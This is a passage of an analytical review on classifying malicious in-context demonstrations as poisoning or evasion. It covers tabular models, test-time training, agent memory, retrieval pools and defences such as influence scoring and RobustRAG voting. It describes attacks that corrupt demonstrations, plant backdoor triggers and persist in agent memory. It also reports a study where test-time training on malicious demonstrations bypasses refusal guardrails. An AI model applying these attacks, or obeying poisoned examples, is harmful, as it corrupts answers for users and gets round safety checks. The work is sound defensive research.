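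The objection has less force against tabular models. Their developers train them mostly on synthetic tables, so the models must get most of their information about a particular table from its labelled rows. To test whether the false label caused the errors, Alparslan inserted the same copies with the true label. These correctly labelled copies reversed only one correct prediction in the whole experiment, and a single copy corrected 79% of TabICL's existing errors and 84% of TabPFN's.

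TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote over the labels in the context. Among the predictions that one false row reversed, genuine rows labelled with the wrong answer held 11% of the weight before the attack. Afterwards, they held 45% and the false row held 31%. The false row therefore seldom decided the vote alone, but it led the model to give more weight to those genuine rows.

Alparslan describes this as sound inference from forged evidence. The predictions follow the label of the copy, the effect increases with the number of copies, and true rows can counteract false ones. When the attacker added one false copy, the prediction did not change for any of the 17 rows that already had an exact duplicate with the true label in the context. These results are good evidence that the models use the rows as examples, but weaker evidence that the inference is sound, because a simple vote among the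 most similar rows could produce all three effects.

Experiments on language models need a similar control, because ICLPoison's wording changes may simply disrupt the model's processing. An experimenter could move the altered wording from the demonstrations to the instruction or the query. If it did as much damage there, the damage would not depend on its being in the demonstrations, and the case for calling the attack poisoning would be weaker.

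### Demonstrations inside a query

The argument for "poisoning" also requires a way to tell demonstrations from queries. For the image classifiers that Oldewage and colleagues attacked, the difference is clear because the support set and the query enter the system separately. Let $g$ be the adaptation procedure, $f$ the classifier, $(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ the support images with their labels, and $x^*$ a new image with the true label $y^*$. An attacker who wants to increase the error $L$ by adding a small change $\delta$ can solve either of two problems:

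$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x^*,\,g(\mathbf{x}+\delta,\mathbf{y})),\,y^*\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x^*+\delta,\,g(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})),\,y^*\big).$$

Oldewage and colleagues call the attack on the left poisoning and the attack on the right evasion. In practice, they compute the attack on the left for a set of images, so that it also works on other images. The tabular models keep a similar separation, because the vector for a context row includes a label and the vector for the new row does not. An attacker therefore cannot disguise the new row as an extra example.

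A text prompt has no such barrier. *ICL-Evader* (He et al.) counts its attack that imitates the prompt's format as evasion. But under the functional reading, the attack is poisoning if the model treats the attacker's text as a demonstration. The classification would then depend on how the model interprets the text, which the website's operators usually cannot observe.

The best reply is to classify text by the role the application gives it. A false example inside a query is then an exploratory attack that exploits the model's failure to follow the layout of the prompt. Operators can apply this rule, but it ignores how the model actually uses the text, and that use was the reason for calling malicious demonstrations poisoning. The objection does not affect systems that keep examples and queries apart, but for language models, the boundary between poisoning and evasion is unclear whenever the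 model may treat part of a query as a demonstration.

### Five properties

A third position is to describe an attack by five properties instead of one label. This proposal is drawn from the cases above, although parts of it have precedents. Barreno and colleagues treat the number of inputs an attack affects as separate from whether it is causative, and say that each axis of their taxonomy is a spectrum. Alparslan leaves the legal category open and then considers when a false row takes effect.

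The attack's effect may last for one answer, for as long as the false example stays in the source, or until someone retrains the model.

An attack may affect one query or many, and one user or everyone who relies on the same examples. Alparslan's attack changed the prediction for the chosen row and barely changed performance on the others. The attack by Oldewage and colleagues lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.6% on the images they used to design it, and also made most predictions on new images wrong.

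**Knowledge of the query.** In Alparslan's example, someone who records the outcomes of past applications then submits their own. They know the query in advance, so they can insert a copy of it with the outcome they want. The attacker in ICLPoison does not know the queries. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* describes an earlier attack whose designers had no feedback from the queries, so they tried to increase the model's error on the support set.

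**Share of corrupted examples.** Barreno and colleagues report a result by Kearns and Li about learners that must keep their error below $\varepsilon$. In general, an attacker can prevent this by controlling a share of the training examples of at least

$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10%, this is about 9%, or less than one example in a prompt of ten. The result concerns worst-case attacks and a particular theory of learning, so it does not predict how a language model with prior knowledge will respond. The share alone is also a poor guide to an attack's effect, since one row in a context of 2,400, about 0.04% of the examples, can reverse a prediction if it is an exact copy of the query.

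A program may keep the demonstrations separate from the query, or it may put both in one text and rely on the model to tell them apart by the layout. In the second case, someone who can write only the query may still be able to add false demonstrations.

The table applies these properties to four attacks. The authors of the first three call them poisoning.

| Attack | Duration | Reach | Attacker knows the query | Corrupted share | Examples and query kept apart |
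|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False row in a table (Alparslan) | While the row is in the context | One chosen row | Yes | 0.04% to 0.23% for one row | Yes |
| Altered support images (Oldewage and colleagues) | While the adapted classifier is in use | Later images in general | No | 20% in the CIFAR-10 test | Yes |
| Altered wording (ICLPoison) | While the pool contains the altered text | Prompts that draw an altered example | No | 10% of the pool or more | By layout only |
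| False demonstration in a query (*ICL-Evader*) | One prompt | One query | Yes, the attacker writes it | None of the application's own examples | By layout only |

The false table row resembles the attack through the query in two important ways: both target one answer, and both attackers know the query. Calling it "poisoning" groups it with attacks that affect many answers. But the label correctly implies that the attacker needs access to the examples, which someone who can only submit queries does not have.

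Access to the model, which is not one of the five properties, can also make a large difference. In a test on another set of photographs, CIFAR-100, Oldewage and colleagues used one model's internal calculations to alter half of the support images. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on that model, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on a similar model with a different image-processing network.

A list of properties is also less convenient than one word, particularly for laws and incident databases that need a fixed category. A more specific name, such as Alparslan's "in-context poisoning", can help because it identifies the data the attacker changed without implying that the model's weights changed.

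## Shared prompts, stored memories and models that train while answering

The damage that malicious demonstrations do depends heavily on where an application keeps them. Suppose someone writes five film reviews with false labels. The reviews could end up in a prompt that one user types, in a fixed prompt that the website sends with every query, or in a pool from which software picks examples for each query. They could also enter the long-term memory of an agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps and saves notes for later use. Some systems use test-time training, briefly training the model on the demonstrations before it answers. A developer may also log conversations and later fine-tune the model on them.

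| Where the reviews are | What changes | Whose answers change | How long the effect lasts | What removes it | Stage reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's prompt | The text of that prompt | That user's | One conversation | Deleting the reviews or starting a new conversation | Exploratory |
| A shared prompt | The template for every prompt | Every user's | As long as the template stays in use | Correcting the template | Causative before launch, exploratory after it |
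| A retrieval pool | Some of the stored examples | Those of users whose queries bring up the false reviews | As long as the reviews stay in the pool | Deleting the reviews and any copies | Causative before launch, exploratory after it |
| An agent's memory | Saved notes | One user's, or those of everyone who shares the memory | As long as the notes exist | Deleting the notes and any later notes based on them | Exploratory |
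| Test-time training | Temporary weights, as well as the prompt | Those of anyone whose query the temporary weights answer | Until the system resets the weights | Resetting the weights and deleting the reviews | Depends on whether a brief update counts as a training stage |
| A log used for fine-tuning | The weights of the next model | Those of everyone who uses that model | As long as the model stays in use | Retraining without the affected conversations, or going back to an earlier model | Causative |

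On the functional reading, all six attacks are causative, provided that the model uses the reviews as examples.

### Prompts, pools and memories

*Thought-Transfer* (2026), a paper on poisoning models that reason before they answer, uses "test-time poisoning" for attacks through demonstrations or system instructions. It argues that these attacks are often impractical because the attacker has to intervene while the model is running. This is a fair objection to an attack on one user's prompt, since the attacker would have to get the false reviews into it, perhaps by publishing a template for others to copy. The objection is weaker for a shared prompt or a pool, where a single edit affects later users without further action by the attacker.

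The way the software selects examples determines how many users' prompts include the false reviews. If it draws five at random from a pool of 1,000, a particular false review appears in 0.5% of prompts. Many applications instead choose the examples most similar to the query, so the false review appears whenever it is among the five most similar. An attacker can therefore spoil answers about one film by writing a false review of it, which will rarely appear in other prompts. An attacker who can predict what the software will retrieve may need to alter much less of the pool than the attacker in the ICLPoison experiments did.

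Because an agent also adds to its own memory, a false label can keep causing errors after someone corrects it. The nearest-neighbour classifier from earlier has stored reviews at 4, 2, −1 and −5, with a false "positive" label on the one at −1. If it also saves each of its answers as a new example, it will label a review at −2 "positive" and store it. Even after someone corrects the label at −1, a review at −3 will get the wrong answer, because its nearest neighbour is the saved review at −2.

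A language-model agent is less predictable than this classifier, because it may ignore a note that conflicts with what it learned in training and may save only some of its answers. But any agent that saves its own conclusions and later relies on them can preserve an error in this way, so whoever cleans the memory needs a record of which notes led to which others.

### Training on the demonstrations before answering

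With test-time training, the system really does run gradient descent on the demonstrations. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned each set of demonstrations into a small training set. (Akyürek also led the 2022 study of transformers trained on linear problems.) Their method removes one demonstration at a time and uses it as a practice query:

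$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k,y_k)\}_{k\neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big).$$

The three film reviews from the first example give three exercises. In each, the model predicts the label of one review given the other two. Changing the order of the reviews produces more exercises. The system then takes a few gradient steps to reduce the model's error on them. These steps change only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the original weights, which stay fixed. Finally, the model answers the real query with the adapter in place and the demonstrations in its prompt.

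If the third review has a false label, that label appears in all three exercises. In one of them, gradient descent pushes the model towards answering "positive" to "Dull from the first scene to the last". In the other two, the false label is part of the prompt. The version of the method that worked best also trains the model to predict the labels of the demonstrations within each exercise, so the false label becomes a target there too. The false label is then included in the prompt for the real query, so it can influence the answer through both the weights and the context.

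On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 50.5% with ten demonstrations in its prompt and 57.8% after test-time training on them. Training on the ten demonstrations separately, without arranging them as prompts, gave only 51.5%. The gain was larger on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, where a model already fine-tuned on similar puzzles improved from 18.3% to 47.1%. If prompting had the same effect as training on the demonstrations, the extra training should have added little. These results do not rule out a milder version of the hypothesis, in which the forward pass performs a few steps of an internal procedure and the model can still benefit from more steps.

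By default, Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each task. On most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one adapter then answered 240 queries. A false demonstration could have affected all 240, but not the queries for other tasks. Because the adapter was reused across queries, it also answers the objection that demonstrations never produce a reusable predictor, at least for this kind of system. The researchers also tried a single adapter for all tasks, which improved results on BIG-Bench Hard but solved seven fewer of the 80 ARC puzzles in their test. The loss on ARC suggests that examples from one task can interfere with another, so a shared adapter could also spread the effect of a false demonstration to other tasks.

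### Layers that train on every token

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built training into the model's architecture. Their layers replace attention and store information about the context in the weights $W$ of a small model $f$. For each token $x_t$, the layer takes a gradient step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t), \qquad \ell(W;x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_Kx_t;W)-\theta_Vx_t\rVert^2 .$$

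The matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ come from the original training and correspond to the key and value matrices of attention. The small model learns to predict each token's value from its key, which requires no labels because both are computed from the text.

A theorem in the paper connects these layers to the constructions by von Oswald and colleagues. If $f$ is linear, $W$ starts at zero, $\eta$ is 1/2 and the layer computes every gradient at the starting weight, its output equals that of linear attention. In the earlier example, with keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, the two gradient steps add 2 and 8 to $W$, so the query 3 gives 10 × 3 = 30, as linear attention did. If the layer instead computes each gradient at its current weight, the first step still moves $W$ to 2, but this weight already predicts the second value, so the second gradient is zero and the output is 6.

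The same layer can therefore be described either as attention or as a model that trains on its context. Sun and colleagues found a faster way to compute the outputs for groups of 16 tokens without calculating the individual gradients or intermediate weights. If poisoning required a program to carry out gradient steps, the same attack could count as poisoning in one program but not in another with identical outputs. The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty because it defines training data as data used to fit learnable parameters. The layer fits $W$ to the context, but Sun and colleagues describe $W$ as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter".

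Every sequence of tokens starts from the same weights $W_0$, set during the original training, and later updates to $W$ apply only to that sequence. One user's false reviews therefore do not affect the next user's answers unless the application carries over the updated weights.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a transformer's own feed-forward networks. As the model reads, it trains the networks in the last quarter of its blocks to predict the next token, taking one gradient step about every 1,000 tokens. Attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so the model relies on the updated weights for earlier information. Each sequence again starts from the same weights. Within a long conversation, however, a false review may still affect the answers after attention can no longer reach it. Deleting the review from the stored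 text would not undo the updates, so the operator would have to return to the starting weights and process the corrected text again. The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough tokens for a gradient step, so a long wrong answer can influence what follows.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also uses the prompt's token sequence as training data before the model responds, but with an update meant to require less computation than full gradients through every adapted layer. All these methods train on instructions and queries as well as demonstrations. As with implicit updates, if everything they process counted as training data, any misleading input would count as poisoning.

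### Malicious demonstrations in the prompt and in training

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) gave models the same malicious demonstrations with and without test-time training. The attacker is the user, who wants the model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. For each of 50 such requests, they supplied five demonstrations, each pairing another prohibited request with the opening words of a compliant answer. They sampled ten responses to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful.

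Across seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, the attack succeeded for 10.9% of requests when the demonstrations were only in the prompt, and for 94.9% after five gradient steps on the demonstrations. The average success rate for individual responses was about 72%. The researchers excluded responses that only repeated the opening words or turned into gibberish, which an automated judge had often mistaken for harmful answers.

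Unlike most of the experiments described earlier, this one puts the same altered examples into both a prompt and a training set, and the two methods clearly differ in their effect on refusals. The size of the difference depends on the amount of training. After a single step, which is closer to what a forward pass could do, the average success rate was about 43%, ranging from 0% for two models to 100% for another. Training itself also accounts for some of the effect. When the models trained only on the text of the prohibited request, without malicious demonstrations, the average success rate rose from 4% to 17%, using the best number of steps for each model.

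Training on demonstrations from one category, such as harassment, also led models to comply with requests in other categories. The researchers separately tested the attack on a commercial fine-tuning service, since no provider offered test-time training. On a model with 120 billion weights, the attack succeeded for 86% of requests after five training steps and for all of them after ten. More training does not always help the attacker, though. On a smaller model, the success rate fell from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten.

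The system discards the updated weights after each response, so this attack does not change other users' answers. The provider can also inspect the update for signs of an attack. Antonelli and colleagues compared each model before and after training to see whether harmful answers had become more probable. In tests on four models, this check detected every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless requests. The researchers expect that an attacker who knows about the check could probably evade it.

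### Updates that carry over to other queries

The risk to other users is greater if the system keeps its updates. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a model trains on queries without being given the right answers. The model answers each query many times, treats the most common answer as correct and adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely. It then uses the new weights for later queries. An attacker doesn't need to supply demonstrations or labels, because any query becomes training data.

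The researchers ran this method on competition mathematics problems with five models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They then mixed in prompts designed to elicit prohibited answers, with these prompts making up about 37% of the data, and trained for longer so that the models still processed as many mathematics problems. They tested three sets of added prompts on each model, and in all 15 combinations accuracy ended lower than without the added prompts. For example, one Llama model with 3 billion weights improved from 22.0% to 31.5% when trained on the mathematics problems alone, but ended between 18.1% and 21.7% when trained on the mixed data.

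The models became less likely to give prohibited answers in 13 of the 15 combinations and more likely in only one, so the effect was usually the opposite of what an attacker would want. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to the majority vote, which they say reinforces whatever a model already tends to do. That does not fit every case, since the smallest model complied with 74% of one set of prompts at the start and none at the end. They also observe that refusals tend to end in the same words, which may explain this case, because similar answers win the vote more easily than varied ones.

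A more deliberate attack combined a prohibited request and a mathematics problem in one prompt, so that the model was rewarded for answering both. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the success rate of other harmful prompts from 1% to 45% and reduced mathematics accuracy to 3.3%. With combined prompts built from a different set of harmful requests, the effect on the same model was small and disappeared during training.

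In these experiments, every training prompt was of the combined type, which few attackers could arrange on a public service. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about research on models that adapt while in use in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. They argue that earlier studies gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as access to other people's data. Under more realistic conditions, they found the adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed". The results of Khattar and colleagues are therefore better evidence that one person's queries can change another's answers than of how often this would happen in practice.

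### Conversations that become training data

A conversation log can have the same effect later, if the website fine-tunes its model on conversations that contain the false reviews. Removing the reviews first may not be enough, because the log also contains the model's answers. If the reviews led the model to label "I wanted my money back" as "positive", training on that answer would reinforce the error.

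A large log offers less protection against poisoning than one might expect. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* notes that deep learning datasets are too large for developers to inspect every sample in practice. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited in *Rapid Poison* (2026), report that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of samples regardless of the dataset's size, whereas in line fitting true examples dilute a false one. It is a separate question whether demonstrations written to mislead a model through its prompt would also mislead it as training samples.

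### Where the two readings diverge

Once fine-tuning begins, the false reviews in the log are poisoning on both the stage and functional readings. The two readings differ on reviews that reach a prompt, a pool or a memory after launch. On the stage reading, these are exploratory because the system is already in service. Test-time training could count as causative on the stage reading if each brief update were its own training stage, but the stage reading would then be the same as the functional one, as with the network detector.

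*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers a notation that suits the functional reading. It describes prompting, retrieval and weight updates as ways of turning a context $c$ into adapted parameters $\theta(c)$, which then produce the prediction $f(x;\theta(c))$. The false reviews are part of $c$ whether they sit in a prompt, a pool or a temporary training set. However, Yao and colleagues prove that adapting parameters is equivalent to adapting implicitly only for squared error, linear predictions and fixed features. The experiments by Antonelli and colleagues illustrate that the same $c$ can have very different effects depending on how a system uses it.

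The same reviews can also end up in several of these places. A user might paste them into a prompt, an agent might save them as notes, and the developer might later train on the log. On the stage reading, the attack changes from exploratory to causative when the developer trains on the log, although the attacker has done nothing new. On the functional reading, the attack was causative from the beginning, but an operator can't tell from that label that deleting the notes is no longer enough and the model itself now needs replacing.

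## What the classification changes for defenders

To deal with false reviews, the operators of the film website must decide whom to distrust, how much to assume an attacker can change, when to test and how to recover. Classifying the attack as "poisoning" suggests different answers from classifying it as "evasion", because each category has its own established defences. Neither set of answers completely fits a shared pool of demonstrations.

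| Decision | Poisoning | Evasion | False review in a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to distrust | Anyone who can change the training data | Anyone who can send an input | Anyone who can change the pool |
| What the attacker can change | A share of the examples | One input, often only slightly | The examples that reach a given prompt |
| When to test | Before release and after each retraining | By attacking the finished model | After each change to the pool |
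| How to recover | Clean the data and retrain | Block the input or strengthen the model | Correct the pool and redo the affected answers |

The term "poisoning" is more useful for the first three decisions because the threat comes from people who can edit the pool, not from users who send queries. For recovery, "evasion" is more useful because it correctly implies that the weights need no cleaning.

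The second row, the attacker's budget, needs the most care. Defences against evasion are often designed for an attacker who can make only a small change to one input, such as altering a few letters, so they offer no guarantee if the attacker can replace a whole demonstration. Defences against poisoning usually limit the share of bad examples instead, but operators have to work out that share for each prompt. Five false reviews of one film are only 0.5% of a pool of 1,000, but if the software picks examples by similarity, they could be the only examples in a prompt about that film.

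A general accuracy test may miss such damage for the same reason. After each change to the pool, the operators should also run queries similar to the changed review, once with that review in the pool and once without it.

### Scoring demonstrations by influence

Poisoning research offers ways to look for bad examples. *DETAIL* (2024) adapts one of them, the influence function, to demonstrations. An influence function estimates how a model's error on a test example would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. For a training example $z_i$, a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ and fitted weights $\hat\theta$, it is

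$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which $z_i$ pushes the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the training error, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated change in the weights. The gradient on the left converts that into a change in the test error. With the sign convention used here, a positive score means the training example helps.

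This formula needs weights that depend on the examples, and a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. *DETAIL* therefore adopts the view of von Oswald and colleagues, among others, that the transformer fits a small internal model to its demonstrations. It runs the prompt through the transformer once and takes the hidden state just before each label, from a layer in the middle of the network, as a vector $m(x)$ for that demonstration. It then fits a ridge regression with weights $\beta$ that predicts the labels from these vectors, and applies the influence function to the regression:

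$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}},z_i) = n\, g_{\text{test}}^{T}\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1} g_i, \qquad g = m(x)^{T}\big(m(x)\beta - y\big) + \lambda\beta .$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $K$ is the sum of the products $m(x_i)^{T}m(x_i)$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. *DETAIL* checks for false labels by computing each demonstration's self-influence, which is its influence when it also serves as the test example. A demonstration with high self-influence strongly affects the regression but still does not fit it.

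In the line-fitting example, the demonstrations are (1, 3), (2, 6) and the false (3, −9). With the inputs as the vectors and $\lambda$ set to zero, the fitted weight is −0.86 and $K$ is 14. The self-influences are about 3, 51 and 80, so the false demonstration ranks first.

If the attacker instead falsifies the first two examples, giving (1, −3), (2, −6) and (3, 9), every answer changes sign and the three scores stay the same, so the true example now ranks first. Self-influence measures how much an example disagrees with the others, so it can find a false label only while the true examples dominate the fit.

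### Detection in language models

*DETAIL* tested the method on open models including Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, with the labels replaced by meaningless letters so that the models had to learn the labelling from the prompt. In each of 100 prompts, the researchers mislabelled four of the 20 demonstrations, then ranked the demonstrations by self-influence. Checking in this order found the wrong labels much faster than checking at random, which would on average find only one of the four in the first five checks.

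*DETAIL* compared its method with a more direct one, leave-one-out, which removes each demonstration in turn and measures how the model's error changes. Leave-one-out did little better than chance and took about ten times as long. *DETAIL* also compressed the hidden states to 1,000 dimensions to save time, and scoring a prompt then took about 0.3 seconds.

Operators can reorder the examples instead of deleting the suspicious ones. In prompts with three false labels, rearranging the demonstrations according to their self-influence raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on three datasets. Deleting examples can help more, but choosing them by their effect on other reviews requires reviews with labels the operators trust. With 20 such validation examples, *DETAIL* computed scores on Vicuna-7B and used them to remove ten demonstrations from prompts for GPT-3.5. Accuracy was on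 average 17.9 points higher than after removing ten at random.

These tests used randomly chosen false labels, not examples designed by an attacker. In the backdoor attack by Zhao and colleagues, every label is true and the attacker adds a trigger sentence only to negative reviews. A linear regression can fit all four reviews in the earlier numerical example exactly, so without a penalty each review would have a self-influence of zero. Validation reviews without the trigger wouldn't reveal the attack either.

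### Whether the scores depend on gradient descent

The success of *DETAIL* is weak evidence that transformers run gradient descent on their demonstrations, because a ridge regression on good features can identify inconsistent labels whatever the transformer does with them. The transfer to GPT-3.5 also suggests that the method doesn't depend on this, since scores computed from another model's hidden states were useful for GPT-3.5.

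Vinay M.S., Van and Wu (2024), in *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, rely even less on an optimizer inside the transformer. To choose prompt examples, they use a language model only to turn labelled texts into vectors, then train a small separate classifier on those vectors. They calculate how much each training text helps the classifier on a validation set, and put the most helpful texts from each class into a language model's prompt.

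The scores describe the small classifier, but they also tracked the prompted model's accuracy. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Llama-2-7B scored 73.0% with the 32 highest-scoring demonstrations and 64.3% with the 32 lowest-scoring. Vinay M.S. and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain this. They write that in-context learning differs significantly from training by gradient updates, and that theoretical work is still needed to connect the two and show that high-influence examples improve in-context learning.

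The argument that defenders need no such theory, only a measure of what each example contributes, is partly right, but it doesn't account for the failure of leave-one-out. Leave-one-out measures an example's effect on the model's answer directly, while the regression only estimates it. A false label may have little effect on one query, especially among 19 other demonstrations, and still be noticeably inconsistent with them. For finding false labels, disagreement among the examples seems to be more informative than their measured effect on one answer.

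Other results from *DETAIL* are harder to interpret. The scores were less useful when the researchers calculated them from a separate sentence-embedding model's vectors instead of the language model's hidden states. This could mean that the scores capture something about how the language model learns, or that its hidden states are better features. On Mamba, a model with a different architecture, the method also did no better than chance at finding false labels in two of four datasets. The researchers suggest that Mamba may be too small to form a good internal optimizer, but poorer features would explain the result equally well.

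A better test would give other detectors the same hidden states. One such detector could flag each demonstration whose label differs from those of its nearest neighbours. If it worked as well as *DETAIL*, the gradient-descent account would have inspired the method but would not explain why it works.

The practical case for estimating influence is stronger than the theoretical one. For CoLA prompts with four demonstrations, the method of Vinay M.S. and colleagues took ten minutes. Three methods that repeatedly prompt the language model with random sets of examples took from 3.5 to more than 80 hours and produced less accurate prompts. On CoLA, however, the small classifier was more accurate (82.8%) than any of the prompted models in the main experiments. An operator with thousands of trusted examples may therefore not need demonstrations for some tasks.

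### Isolation and voting

Operators can also limit the damage without finding the bad examples. Suppose the film website has 18 demonstrations. It splits them across nine prompts, each containing the same query, one positive review and one negative review, and takes the majority answer. Seven prompts produce "negative" and two produce "positive", so the website uses "negative".

Each review appears in only one prompt, so a false one can change only one vote. Two false reviews can turn a 7–2 vote into 5–4 at most, which is still "negative", but three can turn it into 4–5. In general, $t$ false reviews cannot change the result if the winner's lead is greater than $2t$, because each can move only one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After an attack, if the operators see a 7–2 vote and are confident that at most two reviews are false, they know that the true reviews would have produced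 the same answer.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Their defence, RobustRAG, divides the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone and combines the answers. They assume the attacker knows the whole system and can write a limited number of malicious passages with any content.

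For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. In the main setting, malicious passages push the lowest-ranked genuine passages out of the prompt, so Xiang and colleagues count only the votes of the genuine passages that remain. The answer is safe if the winner's lead in those votes is greater than the number of malicious passages. In the 7–2 example, if two malicious passages displace two votes for the winner, the remaining vote is 5–2, and the lead of three is large enough. If three displace three such votes, the remaining vote is 4–2, and the lead of two is too small.

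Voting on free text is harder because correct answers can use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones. Another adds up the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next token from each group of passages. A malicious passage can raise a token's total by at most 1, whatever it contains.

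These limits can be used to calculate certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system will answer correctly whatever the malicious passages contain. With one malicious passage among ten, Llama-2-7B had a certified accuracy of 69% on multiple-choice questions about current events. When there was no attack, its accuracy was 78% with the defence and 79% without it. For short written answers to such questions, certified accuracy was lower, between 31% and 38% across two models and two ways of combining answers. It fell to zero when half of the passages were malicious.

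RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The model answered ten times, but the increase was less than tenfold because each prompt contained only one passage. Larger groups of passages improved ordinary accuracy but weakened the guarantee, since one malicious passage then affected a larger share of the votes.

Demonstrations are harder to isolate than passages because one labelled review rarely defines a task, whereas a single passage may contain the whole answer. In small models, accuracy can collapse when all the demonstrations in a prompt have the same label, which is why each of the nine prompts above contains one demonstration with each label. Tasks that need many examples would probably lose accuracy if the website divided the examples among several prompts. The results for RAG may not carry over to demonstrations, so this would need testing.

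The guarantee covers only text that differs from prompt to prompt. In some of their tests, Xiang and colleagues also give every group the same few demonstrations of how to answer, and a corrupted demonstration could change all the votes. Copies of one false review in several groups would cause a similar problem.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method, draws several sets of three texts from the eight it retrieves and combines their internal vectors instead of counting answers. The sets can overlap, so a given bad text appears in three-eighths of them on average. The rule that one bad text controls one vote therefore does not apply, and any guarantee has to come from how the method combines the vectors.

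### Training models to expect corrupted data

A developer who controls a model's training can also teach it to withstand bad examples, as Anwar and colleagues did with regression models. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, do this for models that learn from rewards. One of their tasks resembles playing five slot machines with different average payouts. The model has to work out which machine pays best from its previous choices and their rewards, which it sees in its context. Its weights stay fixed while it plays.

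The attacker falsifies the rewards the model sees. Sasnauskas and colleagues call this poisoning, even though it happens after training, because it attacks "the learning algorithm implemented in-context". They give the attacker a budget of the kind usual for poisoning, which allows changes to 40% of the rewards and penalizes changes above a certain size.

To build the defence, the researchers train a small transformer and a population of attackers at the same time. The attackers learn to lower the model's true rewards, while the model learns to choose the best machine despite the false rewards. The researchers measure regret, the total reward a player loses by not always choosing the best machine. Over 500 rounds, a player who chose at random would have a regret of about 167.

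| Player | No attack | Attack designed for that player |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without the defence | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer with the defence | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| A standard method adapted to resist corruption | 15.8 | 82.5 |

The defence more than halved the transformer's regret under attack and only slightly worsened its performance when there was no attack. In a different task, finding a goal on a grid, the defence lowered rewards by about 13% when there was no attack.

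The protection also depended on training against the right kind of attacker. When the attacker could adapt its false rewards to the model's earlier choices, the regret of a model trained only against simpler attackers rose to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Training also required correct choices to learn from. When the researchers replaced 30% of these with choices of the second-best machine, the defended model's regret without an attack doubled to 25.9.

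Sasnauskas and colleagues explain the defence in Bayesian terms. A model that has learned which tasks are plausible and how attackers behave can discount rewards that do not fit. Their explanation doesn't require gradient descent in the forward pass, even though the defence treats the context as training data. The models had only a few layers and were not language models, so the figures do not show how well the method would protect a review classifier. The film website could not use the method if it rented its model from another company.

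### Controlling the source

Voting and training both assume that the attacker controls a limited number of examples, and operators have to make sure this is true. Xiang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results, but they call for defences that reduce the number of malicious passages before the model sees them.

For the film website, the equivalent is control over the pool of examples. It could require a second person to approve each new or changed example, and keep every earlier version of the file. It could also limit how many examples from one contributor may appear in a prompt. When it uses voting, it could put all of a contributor's reviews in the same group, so that an attacker with one account would control only one vote, however many reviews they submitted.

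These measures slow additions to the pool, and approval catches only the problems a reviewer notices. A reviewer would probably notice that "Dull from the first scene to the last" is wrongly labeled positive, but could easily approve a correctly labeled review that contains a harmless-looking trigger sentence or in which an attacker has swapped a few words for synonyms. Rewriting or filtering the text can remove some of these changes, but may also alter what the example means.

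### Where each label misleads

Operators who think of the false review as poisoned training data may look for the problem in the model. Scanning the weights for a backdoor would reveal nothing, because the attack did not change them. Retraining would be expensive and would not help, since the new model would receive the same false review in its prompt.

Operators who think of editing the example pool as evasion may check incoming queries one at a time. "I wanted my money back" would pass this check, because it is an honest review from an honest user. According to He and colleagues, who developed the *ICL-Evader* attacks, many older evasion attacks need repeated queries, which the operators of a spam filter could notice and block. Limiting how many queries each user can send would not stop someone who edits the pool, because that attacker need not send any.

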